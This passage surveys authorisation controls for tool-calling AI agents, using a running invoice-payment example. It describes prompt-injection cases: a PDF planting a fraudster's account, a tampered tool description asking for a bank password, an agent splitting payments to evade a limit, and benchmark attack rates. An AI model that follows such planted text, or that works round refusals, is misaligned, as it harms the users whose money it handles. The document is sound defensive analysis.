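This rule finds any hand-over by someone who didn't receive authority in the previous one. If "aud" is missing from an entry, Rego can't evaluate the comparison and the rule reports no violation, so a separate check has to reject incomplete entries. Rego can return more than a yes or no, such as a list of reasons or an instruction to ask a person.

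AWS's analysis software turns Cedar policies into mathematical formulas to find mistakes. It can detect a policy that never allows anything, one that always allows an action, and policies that conflict. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a shop gives bulk discounts except on limited editions, and someone adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders over 200. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though adding a condition looks stricter. The software reports that the new version is more permissive.

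It can't check a rule against what its author meant. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is supposed to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the code requires the amount to be less than 500, so it would refuse exactly $500. The rule contradicts nothing and allows some requests, so none of those checks would flag it.

### What a commercial gateway can check

AWS sells this kind of control as Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between agents and their tools intercepts each call and applies the customer's Cedar policies. It logs every decision (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*).

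The Holm policy wouldn't run there unchanged. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a policy can refer to one principal, claims from that principal's token, and the tool's input. It can't define new kinds of principal or read other context, so it has no dedicated place for the agents in the chain or for a declared intent.

A company could get round this by having its login server write the necessary facts into the token as simple claims, such as "intent_account" and "outside_agent". Cedar could then compare "intent_account" with the account in the call. The model can't change these claims, but the company has to design them itself and get a new token for each task. This method also works only for gateways that use OAuth. If the gateway uses AWS's own identity system, the policy gets the caller's identifier but no claims, so it can again check only the last hop.

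The gateway also leaves a tool off the list it gives an agent if the policies would refuse every call to that tool. If the policies never let Jon pay, an agent working for him wouldn't see create_payment. AWS argues that a model can't try to use a tool it doesn't know about. If a model guesses the name or finds it in a document, the gateway still refuses the call.

### Asking the engine, and asking a person

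A company may buy its enforcement points from one vendor and its policy engine from another. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a common format for the messages between them. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group published it as a final specification in January 2026. A request has a subject, an action, a resource and an optional context:

```json
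{ "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "mara" },
  "action":   { "name": "create_payment",
                "properties": { "amount": 1200,
                                "currency": "EUR" } },
  "resource": { "type": "invoice", "id": "4471" },
  "context":  { "agents": ["planning-agent", "payment-agent"],
                "intent": { "payee": "Holm", "amount": 1200 } } }
```

AuthZEN permits the "agents" and "intent" fields but doesn't define them. An engine that looks for the chain in a field with another name won't find it, so the two vendors have to agree on the fields separately. Logius publishes a profile of the standard for the Dutch government that includes fields for the processing activity behind a request and for verifiable claims. These are closer to a purpose and a proof of identity than anything the base standard defines.

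One message can also contain several questions, and the enforcement point can choose how to treat the answers. It could ask whether Mara may make the payment, then whether the payment agent may, and stop at the first refusal, which computes the intersection of their permissions. Stopping at the first approval instead would compute the union. The engine answers each question independently, though, so an exception for a trusted service would have to come from the engine's own rules.

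The engine returns true or false. To involve a person, it returns false with an explanation, such as a request that the user log in again with a stronger method. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, draft of June 2026) adds a way to mark a refused request as one that somebody may approve. The enforcement point then submits an access request and gets a reference to track it. The refusal stands until the access request is approved.

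Suppose Mara asks the agent to pay Holm's other invoice, for EUR 2,600. The engine refuses but marks the payment as open to approval, and her manager approves it the next morning. The engine then decides again. If Holm's account details changed overnight and the finance department has a rule about recent changes, the engine can still refuse, whereas a system that treated the approval as permission to pay would let the payment through.

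An engine can also allow a call on conditions, called obligations. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more secure version of MCP whose engine can permit a call, deny it, or permit it with obligations, such as hiding personal details in the result. AuthZEN can carry obligations in the explanation that comes with a "true". If the enforcement point can't interpret them, the standard allows it to reject the call but doesn't require it to, so it could let the call through and ignore the obligations. A company that relies on obligations should therefore configure its enforcement points to reject any call whose obligations they can't interpret.

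In SMCP, every tool call includes the delegation chain, a risk level and the sensitivity of the data, and rules can refer to any of these. One example rule from Hou and colleagues allows a sensitive function only if the risk is below medium and the chain contains a verified human. That rule would stop a payment agent that starts paying invoices overnight with no user in the chain. It wouldn't stop Jon, who is a verified human, but the tool's description can also list the roles whose requests it accepts, which would stop him.

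The agent assembles the call, including the risk level, so a misled agent could lower that level. SMCP also records the risk level when the session starts, and the tool should use that record instead.

Hou and colleagues support their design with a worked example and a table that matches 26 risks to its mechanisms, but they report no experiment. According to the table, policy checks prevent hidden instructions from escalating privileges. Whether they do depends on the rules. For example, Mara's request would satisfy the rule "the chain contains a verified human" both before and after the payment agent read the PDF.

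### Checking where each argument came from

AgentCap approaches the misled payment agent differently. Besides checking the declared purpose, it requires sensitive arguments to come from a trusted source. The researchers' policy for a banking tool, slightly shortened, is:

```text
grant send_money {
  action:       write
  intent:       [pay_bill, send_payment]
  trust:        >= 0.8
  requires:     [get_balance]
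  ttl:          30s
  budget:       1
  bound_params: [recipient]
}
```

The agent must declare one of the two accepted purposes, have a trust score of at least 0.8, and already hold a valid token for checking the balance. If it meets all three conditions, it gets a single-use token that lasts 30 seconds.

A misled agent can declare "pay_bill", so the last line matters more. AgentCap records where the values in a task came from. The company marks the user's instruction and fields such as the supplier list as trusted, and free text in documents as untrusted. AgentCap blocks the payment if the recipient's account appears only in Holm's PDF, but the payment can go ahead if the account is also in the supplier list.

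This rule would stop the EUR 9,000 payment to another payee but not a EUR 9,000 payment to Holm, because it covers the recipient and not the amount. A policy author can add the amount to the list, but the policy language has no field for a numerical limit such as Mara's EUR 2,000. An agent that delegates to another can reduce only the number of calls, the lifetime and the number of further hand-overs, so the planning agent couldn't limit the authority it passes on to payments of up to EUR 1,200.

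Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public collections of tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo has 949 attacked tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054. The researchers ran each with two OpenAI models, with and without AgentCap:

| Collection and model | Successful attacks, without → with | User's task completed under attack, without → with |
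|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap lowered the share of tasks GPT-4o completed by 3.1 percentage points on AgentDojo and 11.7 on InjecAgent. For GPT-5.4, the drops were 7.2 and 5.9 points. If one in ten legitimate payments failed, it would be a problem for a finance department, though the department could presumably adjust its rules over time. The checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

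The zeros don't mean that the policy had no gaps. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only tried to change the text of the agent's answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy didn't cover, or got a value in through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. The policy had the same gaps when it was applied to GPT-5.4, but that model didn't follow the attacks that could have used them. The two collections also date from 2024, so nobody wrote their attacks to get round AgentCap.

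The researchers wrote the policies from the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, and froze them before the tests. This was a fair basis for the comparison, but most companies won't have the same advantage, because they don't know in advance everything their staff will ask for. Each figure also comes from a single run, so differences of about a point, such as those in the first two rows for completed tasks, may be chance.

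### After a refusal

A follow-up to *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI*, published by HackerNoon, describes a working version of the essay's proposed loop, built with Cedar and the agent framework OpenClaw. The demonstration adds an enforcement point just before OpenClaw runs a tool. If Cedar denies the call, the agent receives the reason and sometimes a hint about what would be allowed.

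The policies are deliberately simple. They allow reading, protect certain resources, and permit some actions only after a condition is met. The demonstration shows that the loop can work in existing software, but it does not measure how often an agent finds an acceptable plan or a harmful way round the rule.

In the third Holm case, a refusal that gives the reason "account does not match the approved one" could lead the payment agent to use the account on file, as Mara wanted. A reason such as "amount exceeds EUR 2,000" is riskier, because the agent might try to split the invoice of EUR 2,600 into two payments of EUR 1,300. The Holm policy would refuse both, because it requires the amount to equal the one in the intent record. If it only required the amount to be "no more than" the one in the record, both payments could go through once a person had approved EUR 2,600 as the intent but left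 Mara's limit unchanged.

So the wording of a refusal is a security decision too. An AuthZEN example gives administrators the identifier of the policy that failed and tells the user only to contact an administrator. An agent that received the user's message would have little information about how to proceed, but it also wouldn't learn where the limit was.

AgentCap also returns its reasons to the agent, but it lowers the agent's trust score after each refusal. The score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% of its current value with every refusal or suspicious result, so three in a row take it to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. After the second, the agent can no longer change anything, and after the third, AgentCap revokes all the agent's tokens and isolates it. Each normal result raises the score by only 1% of the gap between it and 1.

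Under the sample policy, which requires 0.8 for send_money, a single refusal would therefore stop the agent from paying anyone until 79 normal results in a row brought it back to 0.8. Even an honest mistake, such as trying to pay before checking the balance, would have this effect. An attacker who planted text that led to three refusals could also shut the payment agent down without stealing anything.

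The researchers tried 23 settings, with isolation after one to ten incidents, so a company can choose to allow more incidents before isolation. It would probably do better to base the response on the reason for each incident. An agent that skipped a balance check can safely try again, while one that tried to send EUR 9,000 to an unknown account should stop until a person has looked at the invoice.

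## What would a session identifier and other extra claims add?

The policy for the Holm payment would allow the same payment twice, and a duplicate can occur without any attack. Suppose the payment agent sends the EUR 1,200 for invoice 4471, but the connection fails before the answer comes back. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, so it repeats the call and the company pays twice. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent work, lists such retries among the problems that a check on the first call can't solve.

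A limit on a whole task fails in much the same way. Mara asks the assistant to pay five of Holm's invoices, and the company allows at most EUR 3,000 per task. Each invoice is under her own limit of EUR 2,000, but together they come to EUR 3,450. An engine that checks each call separately would allow all five.

To catch either problem, the engine needs a record of what has already happened and a way to link calls that belong together. A session identifier links them with a shared value that marks them as one piece of work.

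### Keeping count

Say the company's login server gives Mara's task the identifier s-88. The enforcement point keeps a record under that name, with the user, the limit, the invoices paid and the total so far. For each call, it would:

1. Find the session record, and refuse the call if there is none or if it belongs to another user.
2. Check whether the session has already paid this invoice. If so, return the earlier result instead of paying again.
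3. Add the amount to the total, and refuse if the new total is over the limit.
4. Save the invoice number and the new total, then pass the call to the payment tool.

| Call | Invoice | Amount | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4471 | EUR 1,200 | EUR 1,200 | Allow |
| 2 (a retry) | 4471 | EUR 1,200 | – | Return the first result |
| 3 | 4476 | EUR 450 | EUR 1,650 | Allow |
| 4 | 4480 | EUR 600 | EUR 2,250 | Allow |
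| 5 | 4483 | EUR 500 | EUR 2,750 | Allow |
| 6 | 4490 | EUR 700 | EUR 3,450 | **Refuse** |

The total alone wouldn't have stopped the retry, because two payments of EUR 1,200 come to only EUR 2,400.

It also matters when the enforcement point saves the record. If it waits for the payment tool's confirmation and that confirmation is lost, it has no record of the payment and allows the retry. If it saves the record beforehand and the payment then fails, Mara loses EUR 1,200 of her limit until someone corrects the total. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that takes the cautious option and updates its budgets before each action. In one test, the budget allowed two transfers and the system blocked the third.

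A session record can't catch a duplicate in another session, such as when Mara forgets and asks again tomorrow. The accounts system should therefore check invoice numbers itself. It can't enforce the task limit, because it has no record of which payments belong to which task.

### Which identifier to count against

Several identifiers may accompany a call, and a limit attached to the wrong one will either block too much or never take effect:

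| Identifier | What it marks | A EUR 3,000 limit attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| User login | The time from when Mara signs in until she signs out | All her tasks that day would share the limit |
| Session | One piece of work, here the five invoices | Works as the company intended |
| Transaction | Everything that one request into the company's systems sets off | Would start afresh for each invoice if the agent requests the payments separately |
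| Request | One message, so that the caller can match the answer to it | Would start afresh with every call |

Besides the transaction identifier, the agent tokens in Raut's draft can contain a "session_id". The agent's own software supplies this value, and Raut forbids tools and the token service from basing access decisions on it. It lets the agent's owners find the matching entries in their logs. A dishonest agent can make one up or copy another agent's, which may mislead an investigator but doesn't give the agent any access.

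### Sessions in MCP

MCP can't supply the identifier because it no longer has sessions. Dropping them made remote servers easier to run, because sessions required a shared store and a network that sent each client back to the same machine.

In the current version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server that needs to remember something between calls creates a "handle", which the client returns as an ordinary tool argument. This is convenient, but the language model writes those arguments, so it may confuse two handles or copy one that somebody planted in a document.

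A handle or session identifier must therefore never serve as proof of identity. If the payment tool treated every call with Mara's handle as hers, Jon could spend her limit by sending the same handle. A long random handle would be hard to guess, but he might find it in a log or error message. The tool should first verify the token and then check that the user and agent named in the token match the session record. A company can also put the session identifier inside the signed token, where the model can't change it.

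### Who opens the session, and where the total is kept

If the payment agent could open sessions itself, it could get a new limit of EUR 3,000 whenever it needed one. Muruaga tried a version of this attack, in which an agent read a confidential document in one session and sent it out in another. The system allowed it because its limits apply only within a session. The service that opens sessions should therefore require a new request from Mara. The company would also need a daily limit for each person, in case a user deliberately splits the work across sessions.

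The session must also be tied to the request chain. Otherwise the planning agent could attach a chain from one of Mara's tasks to another task that has more of its limit left. Both tasks would be hers, so checking her name wouldn't reveal the switch. A single signature covering both the session identifier and the chain would prevent this.

Simultaneous calls are a harder problem. Suppose the total is EUR 2,250 and the payments of EUR 500 and EUR 700 reach two gateways at the same time. One gateway calculates a new total of EUR 2,750 and the other EUR 2,950. Each allows its payment, so the company has spent EUR 3,450.

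Muruaga's guarantees assume that one component admits the calls in a session one at a time. This prevents the error, but every gateway then depends on the same record. A gateway that can't reach the record has to refuse payments or risk going over the limit.

*Concordat* (2026), which describes software for running agents in sessions, divides the budget instead. When an agent hands over work, the software moves part of that agent's budget to the recipient, so they can't both spend it. The planning agent could give one payment agent EUR 1,800 and another EUR 1,200, and the gateways wouldn't need a common total. But one agent may have EUR 400 left over while the other can't pay a EUR 500 invoice.

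An early version of the software accepted negative allowances. An agent with EUR 3,000 that handed over minus EUR 5,000 would have ended up with EUR 8,000. The developers fixed this in the next version.

### Forbidden combinations

An agent may have good reasons to read supplier contracts and to email people outside the company. If it does both in one task, it could send a contract to a competitor, even though each call is within its permissions.

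Muruaga's system sorts calls into action types, such as "read" and "send_external". A gateway outside the model keeps a history of the types used in the session. The company lists pairs that must not occur together, and the gateway applies this rule:

```text
refuse a call of type t  if the session already contains
a call of type s  and  {s, t} is a forbidden pair
```

When one agent hands work to another, the system combines their limits much as MAPL does. It keeps only the permissions both agents have, along with every forbidden pair from either agent. The history also carries over, so an agent can't read a contract and then have another agent email it.

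Muruaga proves that no sequence of allowed calls can cause a harmful outcome that depends on a forbidden pair. Whichever of the two calls comes second, the gateway already has the other in its history and refuses. The proof requires a complete list of forbidden pairs. On the 544 data-theft cases in InjecAgent, the system blocked every attack with the full list, but 39.9% of the attacks succeeded when one pair was missing.

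An attacker may also avoid a forbidden pair by taking an extra step, such as copying the contract to a file and sending that file through an internal channel. The system can forbid longer sequences in a fixed order, but only if someone anticipates them.

The method is weaker for payments. To pay Holm, an agent has to read an invoice and then send money, so the declared intent has to permit that pair. A payment to a fraudster involves the same two action types. The gateway could distinguish the two payments if the company registered each supplier's account as a separate resource, but Muruaga leaves general checks on a call's arguments to other software. In the InjecAgent cases aimed at direct harm instead of data theft, 60.4% of attacks still succeeded, because a single permitted action was enough.

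In a more demanding test, Muruaga assumed that the attacker already controlled the model, and inserted the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one in 609 cases from AgentDojo. Only 18 attacks succeeded. In 14, the attack had the same action type as the user's task, and in the other four, a pair that should have been forbidden was missing from the list. None sent data out or made a new payment, but two altered a scheduled payment.

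The system also interfered with legitimate tasks. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 under attack, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 68.8% to 50.0%, or to 58.8% when a simulated person approved the calls that needed approval. Muruaga wrote the rules for each set of tasks and corrected their faults before the final runs, so a company starting from scratch may see worse results.

### Steps that earlier steps must support

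A session history also lets the engine require steps to happen in order, for example by refusing a payment until someone has checked the invoice for duplicates. In a simple case, AgentCap requires a balance check before a transfer. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, extend the idea by requiring every call after the first to draw its authority from a step that the system has already accepted in the same session.

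In one example, a user asks an assistant to find free times in a calendar. The assistant looks them up, then starts searching the user's email for background and prepares to message colleagues. The user's account permits all of these actions, but the user asked only for the free times.

Their checker works at the controller, the program that passes the agent's calls to the tools:

1. A trusted service gives the session a grant, with its permitted actions, resources, purpose and conditions.
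2. When a tool returns a result, the controller saves a hash of it and notes which resources it came from.
3. For the next call, the controller finds the accepted step whose result the call uses, and loads the authority left after that step.
4. The call must stay within that authority. Every resource it refers to must come from the grant or from a verified result.
5. If the controller accepts the call, the authority for later steps stays the same or shrinks. A refused call leaves nothing for later steps to build on.

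The email search fails at the fourth step, because nothing in the grant or the calendar result permits access to email.

The checker wouldn't stop the double payment, though. None of its rules keeps a running total, and a retry inherits the same authority as the first call because it relies on the same invoice lookup. The prototype might also block a legitimate payment. It rejects any call that uses results from two different steps, and the payment agent may well take the amount from the invoice and the account from the supplier list. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the restriction and leave a rule for combining steps to future work.

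They tested the checker on 1,248 workflows they had constructed, of which it should have blocked 1,008. It blocked all of them, while the best simpler method, a list of approved tools combined with a history of resources, missed 509. But the correct answers came from the same rules the checker enforces, so the result mostly shows that the checker follows its rules.

The next test is more informative. A language model planned 300 workflows without any information about the checker, and the researchers kept only decisions whose correct answer was clear from the calls. The checker blocked 207 of the 223 improper calls it encountered (92.8%), while the simpler method blocked 163 of 237 (68.8%). In a third test, with a real MCP file server, the checker stopped nine unsafe calls out of 29 before they reached the server. 99% of checks took less than 0.4 milliseconds, with the session records in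 memory on one machine.

### Cancelling one task

If Mara discovers that a colleague has already paid Holm's invoices, the company can cancel session s-88. The enforcement points then refuse any further call in that session, and her other work continues. Without a session identifier, the company would have to cancel her login, which would stop everything she is doing, or the payment agent's credential, which would stop the whole finance department.

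A company may also need to withdraw a single hand-over, perhaps because the planning agent turns out to be faulty. This gets complicated when agents are shared. Suppose the payment agent also takes work from a payroll agent, and passes currency conversions to an agent at a bank. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out which agents should lose their authority. They treat the hand-overs as arrows in a graph G, where reach(G) is the set of agents that can be reached by following arrows from a trusted starting point. If the company withdraws the hand-over e, the agents that lose authority are:

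```text
T(e, G)  =  reach(G)  −  reach(G without e)
```

An agent loses its authority only if every route to it went through the withdrawn hand-over, e. The payment agent can still be reached through the payroll agent, so it and the bank's agent keep working. A simpler system that cancels everything downstream of e would stop both unnecessarily. If there were no payroll agent, both should stop, but a company that cancels authority only in its own systems would leave the bank's agent authorised.

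Withdrawing two hand-overs at once can also cause mistakes. If the company withdraws the hand-overs from both the planning agent and the payroll agent, the payment agent should stop. A program that checks each withdrawal separately finds another route to the payment agent both times, so it stops no agents. In about 21% of the batches of withdrawals on randomly generated graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent that should have stopped.

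VERA's tests used 25 combinations of workflow and input in the agent framework LangGraph, with 20 runs of each. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another route, VERA always kept the agent working, while cancelling everything downstream always stopped it. This follows from the definitions, so the result is better evidence that the code works than that the idea is good. The more interesting finding is that 13 of the 25 combinations contained a shared agent, although the researchers chose the workflows.

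The formula doesn't replace a session identifier. The payment agent remains authorised because of its payroll work, so it might still make a payment that the faulty planning agent had already passed to it. VERA notes that authority tied to a particular route needs a different formula. With a session identifier, the payment tool can refuse that payment and still accept payroll.

Any cancellation also takes time to reach the enforcement points. VERA leaves delivery to other software but estimates how many calls could slip through:

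```text
calls at risk  =  v × ( TTL + δ )
```

Here v is the rate of calls, TTL is how long an enforcement point relies on its saved copy of the agent's status, and δ is the delivery time. If an agent pays one invoice a minute, the saved copy lasts five minutes and delivery takes one minute, up to six payments could go out after the cancellation.

### Records that can be joined

An identifier that stays the same throughout a task also lets an auditor connect entries from different logs. For example, an auditor could use the transaction identifier to search the log of Raut's token service for every agent that requested a token for the Holm payment.

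Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, puts the history into the token. HDP, short for Human Delegation Provenance, starts with a signed record of the person, what they authorised, the session and an expiry time. Every hand-over then adds an entry for the new hop, with the agent's name and a summary of what it did. The signature on each hop covers everything before it:

```text
signature n  =  sign( first signature, hop 1, ..., hop n−1, new hop )
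```

If someone changes an early hop, its signature and all the later ones fail. To check a token, a tool needs only the issuer's public key, the time and the current session identifier, so it can do this offline. It compares the identifier in the token with the current one, which prevents anyone from reusing a token from an earlier session. The tool has to get the current identifier from somewhere other than the token. MCP no longer supplies one, so the company would have to provide it.

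Within the right session, however, a token works any number of times until it expires, by default after 24 hours, so HDP would accept Mara's payment twice. HDP also relies on other software to compare an action with what the person authorised.

The signatures have two further weaknesses. In version 0.1, every hop is signed with the issuer's key. If the agents hold that key, any of them can rewrite the history, as the dishonest hospital agent did in the NTNU prototype. If only the issuer holds it, the issuer must sign every hand-over. The signatures also don't fix the number of hops, so an agent could remove the latest ones and send on a shorter history that still passes the signature checks. Muruaga warns that entries can be removed from the end of a log in the same way, and suggests regularly publishing the hash of the latest entry.

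### Other claims worth adding

Other claims can answer questions that the chain, the intent and the session leave open. In this table, a digest is a hash that identifies an exact version of something:

| Claim | Decision it makes possible | Who can vouch for it | What a false value does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time number | Refuse a copy of an earlier request | Whoever signs the request, with the tool keeping a list of used numbers | A new number on a copied request lets it through, and an accidental repeat blocks a genuine one |
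| Expiry time | Refuse old authority | The token's issuer | A late time keeps withdrawn authority alive |
| Remaining budget | Refuse a payment that would exceed the task's limit | The service that keeps the total | Too high a figure permits overspending |
| Agent software digest | Accept only approved versions of an agent | The system that installs or runs the agent | An altered agent passes as the approved one |
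| Tool definition digest | Stop if a tool's description has changed since approval | The tool's provider, with the company's record of what it approved | The agent follows a description that nobody has reviewed |
| Data sensitivity label | Keep confidential data away from outside services | The system the data came from | Too low a label permits a leak, and too high a label blocks ordinary work |
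| Proof of recent human approval | Allow a risky action | A service that the approver logs in to | The action goes ahead although nobody agreed to it |

As with the declared intent, none of these should rest on the agent's word alone.

A one-time number also doesn't prevent duplicate payments from retries. If the payment agent signs a new request after the connection fails, that request gets a new number, so the tool can't use the number to identify it as a copy. To catch the duplicate, the enforcement point has to recognise that both requests are for the same invoice.

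The tool definition matters because the model uses a tool's description to decide how to use the tool. If someone changed the description of create_payment to tell agents to include the company's bank password, the model might comply. Zhou and Zhang describe one defence, ETDI, in which the provider signs each version of the description. The signature shows who wrote that version, but the company still has to decide whether it is safe.

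Sensitivity labels can be more precise than "confidential". In *ChainCaps* (2026), each piece of data carries a list of the places it may still go, and where the data came from limits which places can be on that list. Holm's bank details could go to the payment tool but not to a website. A label has to stay with the data when an agent summarises or copies it. Otherwise, the agent could remove the restriction by rewriting the text.

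A proof of approval needs the most detail, because "Mara approved" could apply to almost anything. Muruaga's system calculates an impact score from how hard an action is to undo, how much it could affect and how sensitive the data is. Above a set score, the agent needs an approval token that works once, for one action with exact arguments in one session. If Mara approves EUR 1,200 to Holm, the agent can't use her approval for EUR 9,000, or for the same payment tomorrow. In Muruaga's tests, the system rejected approval tokens that were expired, already used, from another session or presented with different arguments.

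## How well can software turn a request into enforceable limits?

So far, every rule for the Holm payment has relied on a record that already contained the right invoice, account and amount. But Mara supplied only a sentence, which a program has to turn into that record. If the program gets the amount wrong, the policy engine will enforce the wrong amount.

Surapani and colleagues call the finished record an authorisation envelope. It sets out which operations, objects and recipients a task may involve, how long the authorisation lasts, and how far agents may pass the work on. They see translating a request into these limits, not the token format, as the unsolved problem. A request like "triage these tickets" contains a goal but none of the limits, so a model has to infer them.

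Some limits can't be known when the user makes the request. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". No fixed scope can express that amount, because the agent still has to look up the balance. The paper proposes treating the task itself as the authorisation, which would cover only what the task requires and expire when the task ends. This would remove separate permission prompts, but some program would still have to work out what the task requires.

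In early 2025, South and colleagues proposed converting such instructions into structured permissions that people can review and audit. Several groups have since built systems that do this. The systems differ mainly in what they may read, what they write, and when they set the limits.

### An intent certificate, step by step

Zhu and Wang, who distinguish expressed, inferred and authorised intent, store the result in an intent certificate. This is a short-lived record that a gateway creates for one request and keeps on the server. The Holm payment would go through these stages:

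1. The gateway takes the text of Mara's authenticated message and computes its hash, which ties the certificate to that message.
2. A classifier sorts the request into classes such as read, create, update, delete and export. It also extracts the resources and limits she mentioned. The classifier can be a set of fixed rules, a language model or both.
3. The gateway issues the certificate and ties it to Mara, the application and the session.
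4. The gateway removes from the agent's tool list every tool that the certificate doesn't justify.
5. The model proposes a call, and the gateway compares the tool, the arguments and the likely effect with the certificate.
6. The gateway decides what happens to the call and logs the decision.
7. The certificate expires.

After the third stage, a simplified certificate might look like this:

```json
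{ "requestHash": "sha256:...",
  "subjectBinding": { "actorId": "mara",
                      "appId": "finance-assistant" },
  "intentClasses": ["read", "create"],
  "deniedIntentClasses": ["update", "delete", "export"],
  "resourceBounds": { "invoice": "4471", "payee": "Holm",
                      "account": "DE02...8603" },
  "effectBounds": { "maxAmountEur": 1200, "maxPayments": 1 },
  "confidence": 0.93,
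  "maxRoutingOutcome": "confirm" }
```

Suppose the payment agent normally has four tools, which read invoices, create payments, change supplier details and export the ledger. The certificate allows only the first two. Because a request can only narrow standing policy, a mistake by the classifier can't give the agent a tool it doesn't normally have.

A tool that stays on the list can still do damage if the model gives it the wrong arguments. The fifth stage therefore accepts a call only if all of these are true:

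```text
the tool's class is among the allowed classes
the tool's class is not among the denied classes
the invoice, payee and account are within the resource bounds
the estimated effect is within the effect bounds
```

The gateway estimates a call's effect from the tool's schema and description, or by running a preflight, a trial that computes what the call would do without carrying it out. If the gateway can't put any limit on the effect, it blocks the call.

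The gateway can deny the call, ask for clarification, save a draft for review, run a preflight, ask for confirmation, or execute the call. If a call fails the comparison, the gateway can only deny it or ask for clarification. Mara's payment passes, but she has to confirm it because payments are high-risk. The gateway executes a call directly only if the action is low-risk and has a high-confidence certificate.

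The design also lets a certificate expire once its action is complete, which would stop the payment agent from paying Holm twice. So far, the prototype's certificates expire only at a set time, so other parts of the gateway have to prevent duplicates.

### What the models got wrong

Zhu and Wang first tested how well three open-weight language models could write certificates, using 55 made-up requests. The models identified the class of action correctly in 73–85% of cases but extracted the exact resources in only 18–58%. GPT-OSS-120B was the best at extracting resources, but marked 86% of the high-risk requests for immediate execution. The gateway overrides that setting, so the error matters less than a missing amount or account would.

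A simple rule-based classifier extracted the right resources in 90% of cases, and a version that also used information about the workflow reached 99%. These results don't show that fixed rules beat language models here, because the researchers tested the rule-based classifiers on a different set of 176 cases. They had generated those cases from their own templates, unlike the requests real clerks write.

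In the full test, the models wrote both the certificates and the tool calls. Zhu and Wang ran 34 tasks three times with each model, for a total of 306 trials. In 198 of these, the request was ambiguous or there was an attack. The gateway executed no harmful calls, but it accepted 40 calls it should have refused, saving them as drafts. In 24 of the 40, the attack had increased an amount. In the other 16, a misleading tool description had disguised a deletion as the creation of a record.

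In the first kind of failure, the certificate for Mara's request would include "create a payment" but omit the EUR 1,200. Her standing limit of EUR 2,000 would still block a call for EUR 12,000. A call for EUR 1,900 would become a draft, and she would have to notice the wrong amount when she reviewed it. Zhu and Wang rightly count such drafts as failures, because a person who reviews many drafts may approve a bad one.

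None of the 108 trials with legitimate tasks completed the task, and only 36 produced a draft that somebody could approve. In 67 trials, the model produced a malformed call, which suggests that clumsy tool use caused more of the failures than strict limits did. But the researchers didn't run the same models without certificates, so we can't tell how many failures the certificates caused.

They then recalculated the results with stricter rules for amounts and resources. This removed all 40 unsafe drafts but also cut the useful drafts from 36 to 15. They wrote these rules after looking at the failures, so new attacks might still get through.

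Another part of the evaluation used certificates that the researchers had written. Without certificates, unjustified tools or drafts appeared in every attack or ambiguous case, and adding certificates eliminated them. This confirms that the gateway enforces a correct certificate. It doesn't show that certificates prevented harmful actions, because the older gateway underneath already turned risky calls into drafts and executed none of them.

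Zhu and Wang wrote all the tasks and the correct answers. They also adapted 12 tasks from the patterns of four public test collections. In 24 trials of these tasks, the gateway accepted 5 unsafe drafts. The results can't be compared with published scores on the original collections because the tasks only imitate them.

### Writing the limits before the agent reads anything

The safest time to write the limits is before the agent opens a document that somebody may have tampered with. Conseca, the system described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), does this. A language model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and context that the developer has marked as trusted, such as the date and the list of email addresses. It writes a policy for that one task, with a reason for each rule, and ordinary code then checks every call against the policy. The agent can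 read hostile text later, but that text never reaches the model that writes the policy.

In their example, a user called Alice asks for replies to urgent work emails. The model forbids deleting emails and allows sending them only if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work address and the subject contains "urgent". Two of these conditions are flawed. The recipient condition only checks that the address contains "@work.com", so it would also accept an outside address such as bob@work.com.example.net. And if an urgent email has the subject "Server down", the agent can't reply under that subject. A person who read only the reasons for the rules would probably miss both mistakes.

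Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks of their own, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024:

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked the planted request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| No changes at all | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The numbers of completed tasks are averages over five runs. The attack was a single email with instructions to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This is promising, but one planted email isn't enough to calculate a success rate for attacks.

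Conseca completed two fewer tasks than the unprotected agent, partly because the policy blocked steps that weren't strictly necessary. For example, it stopped the agent from creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent failed to find another way.

Writing all the limits in advance also rules out requests whose details are in a document, such as Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". Mara's "pay whatever is due this week" has the same problem, because before anyone has read the invoices, the model can only allow payments to every supplier or to none.

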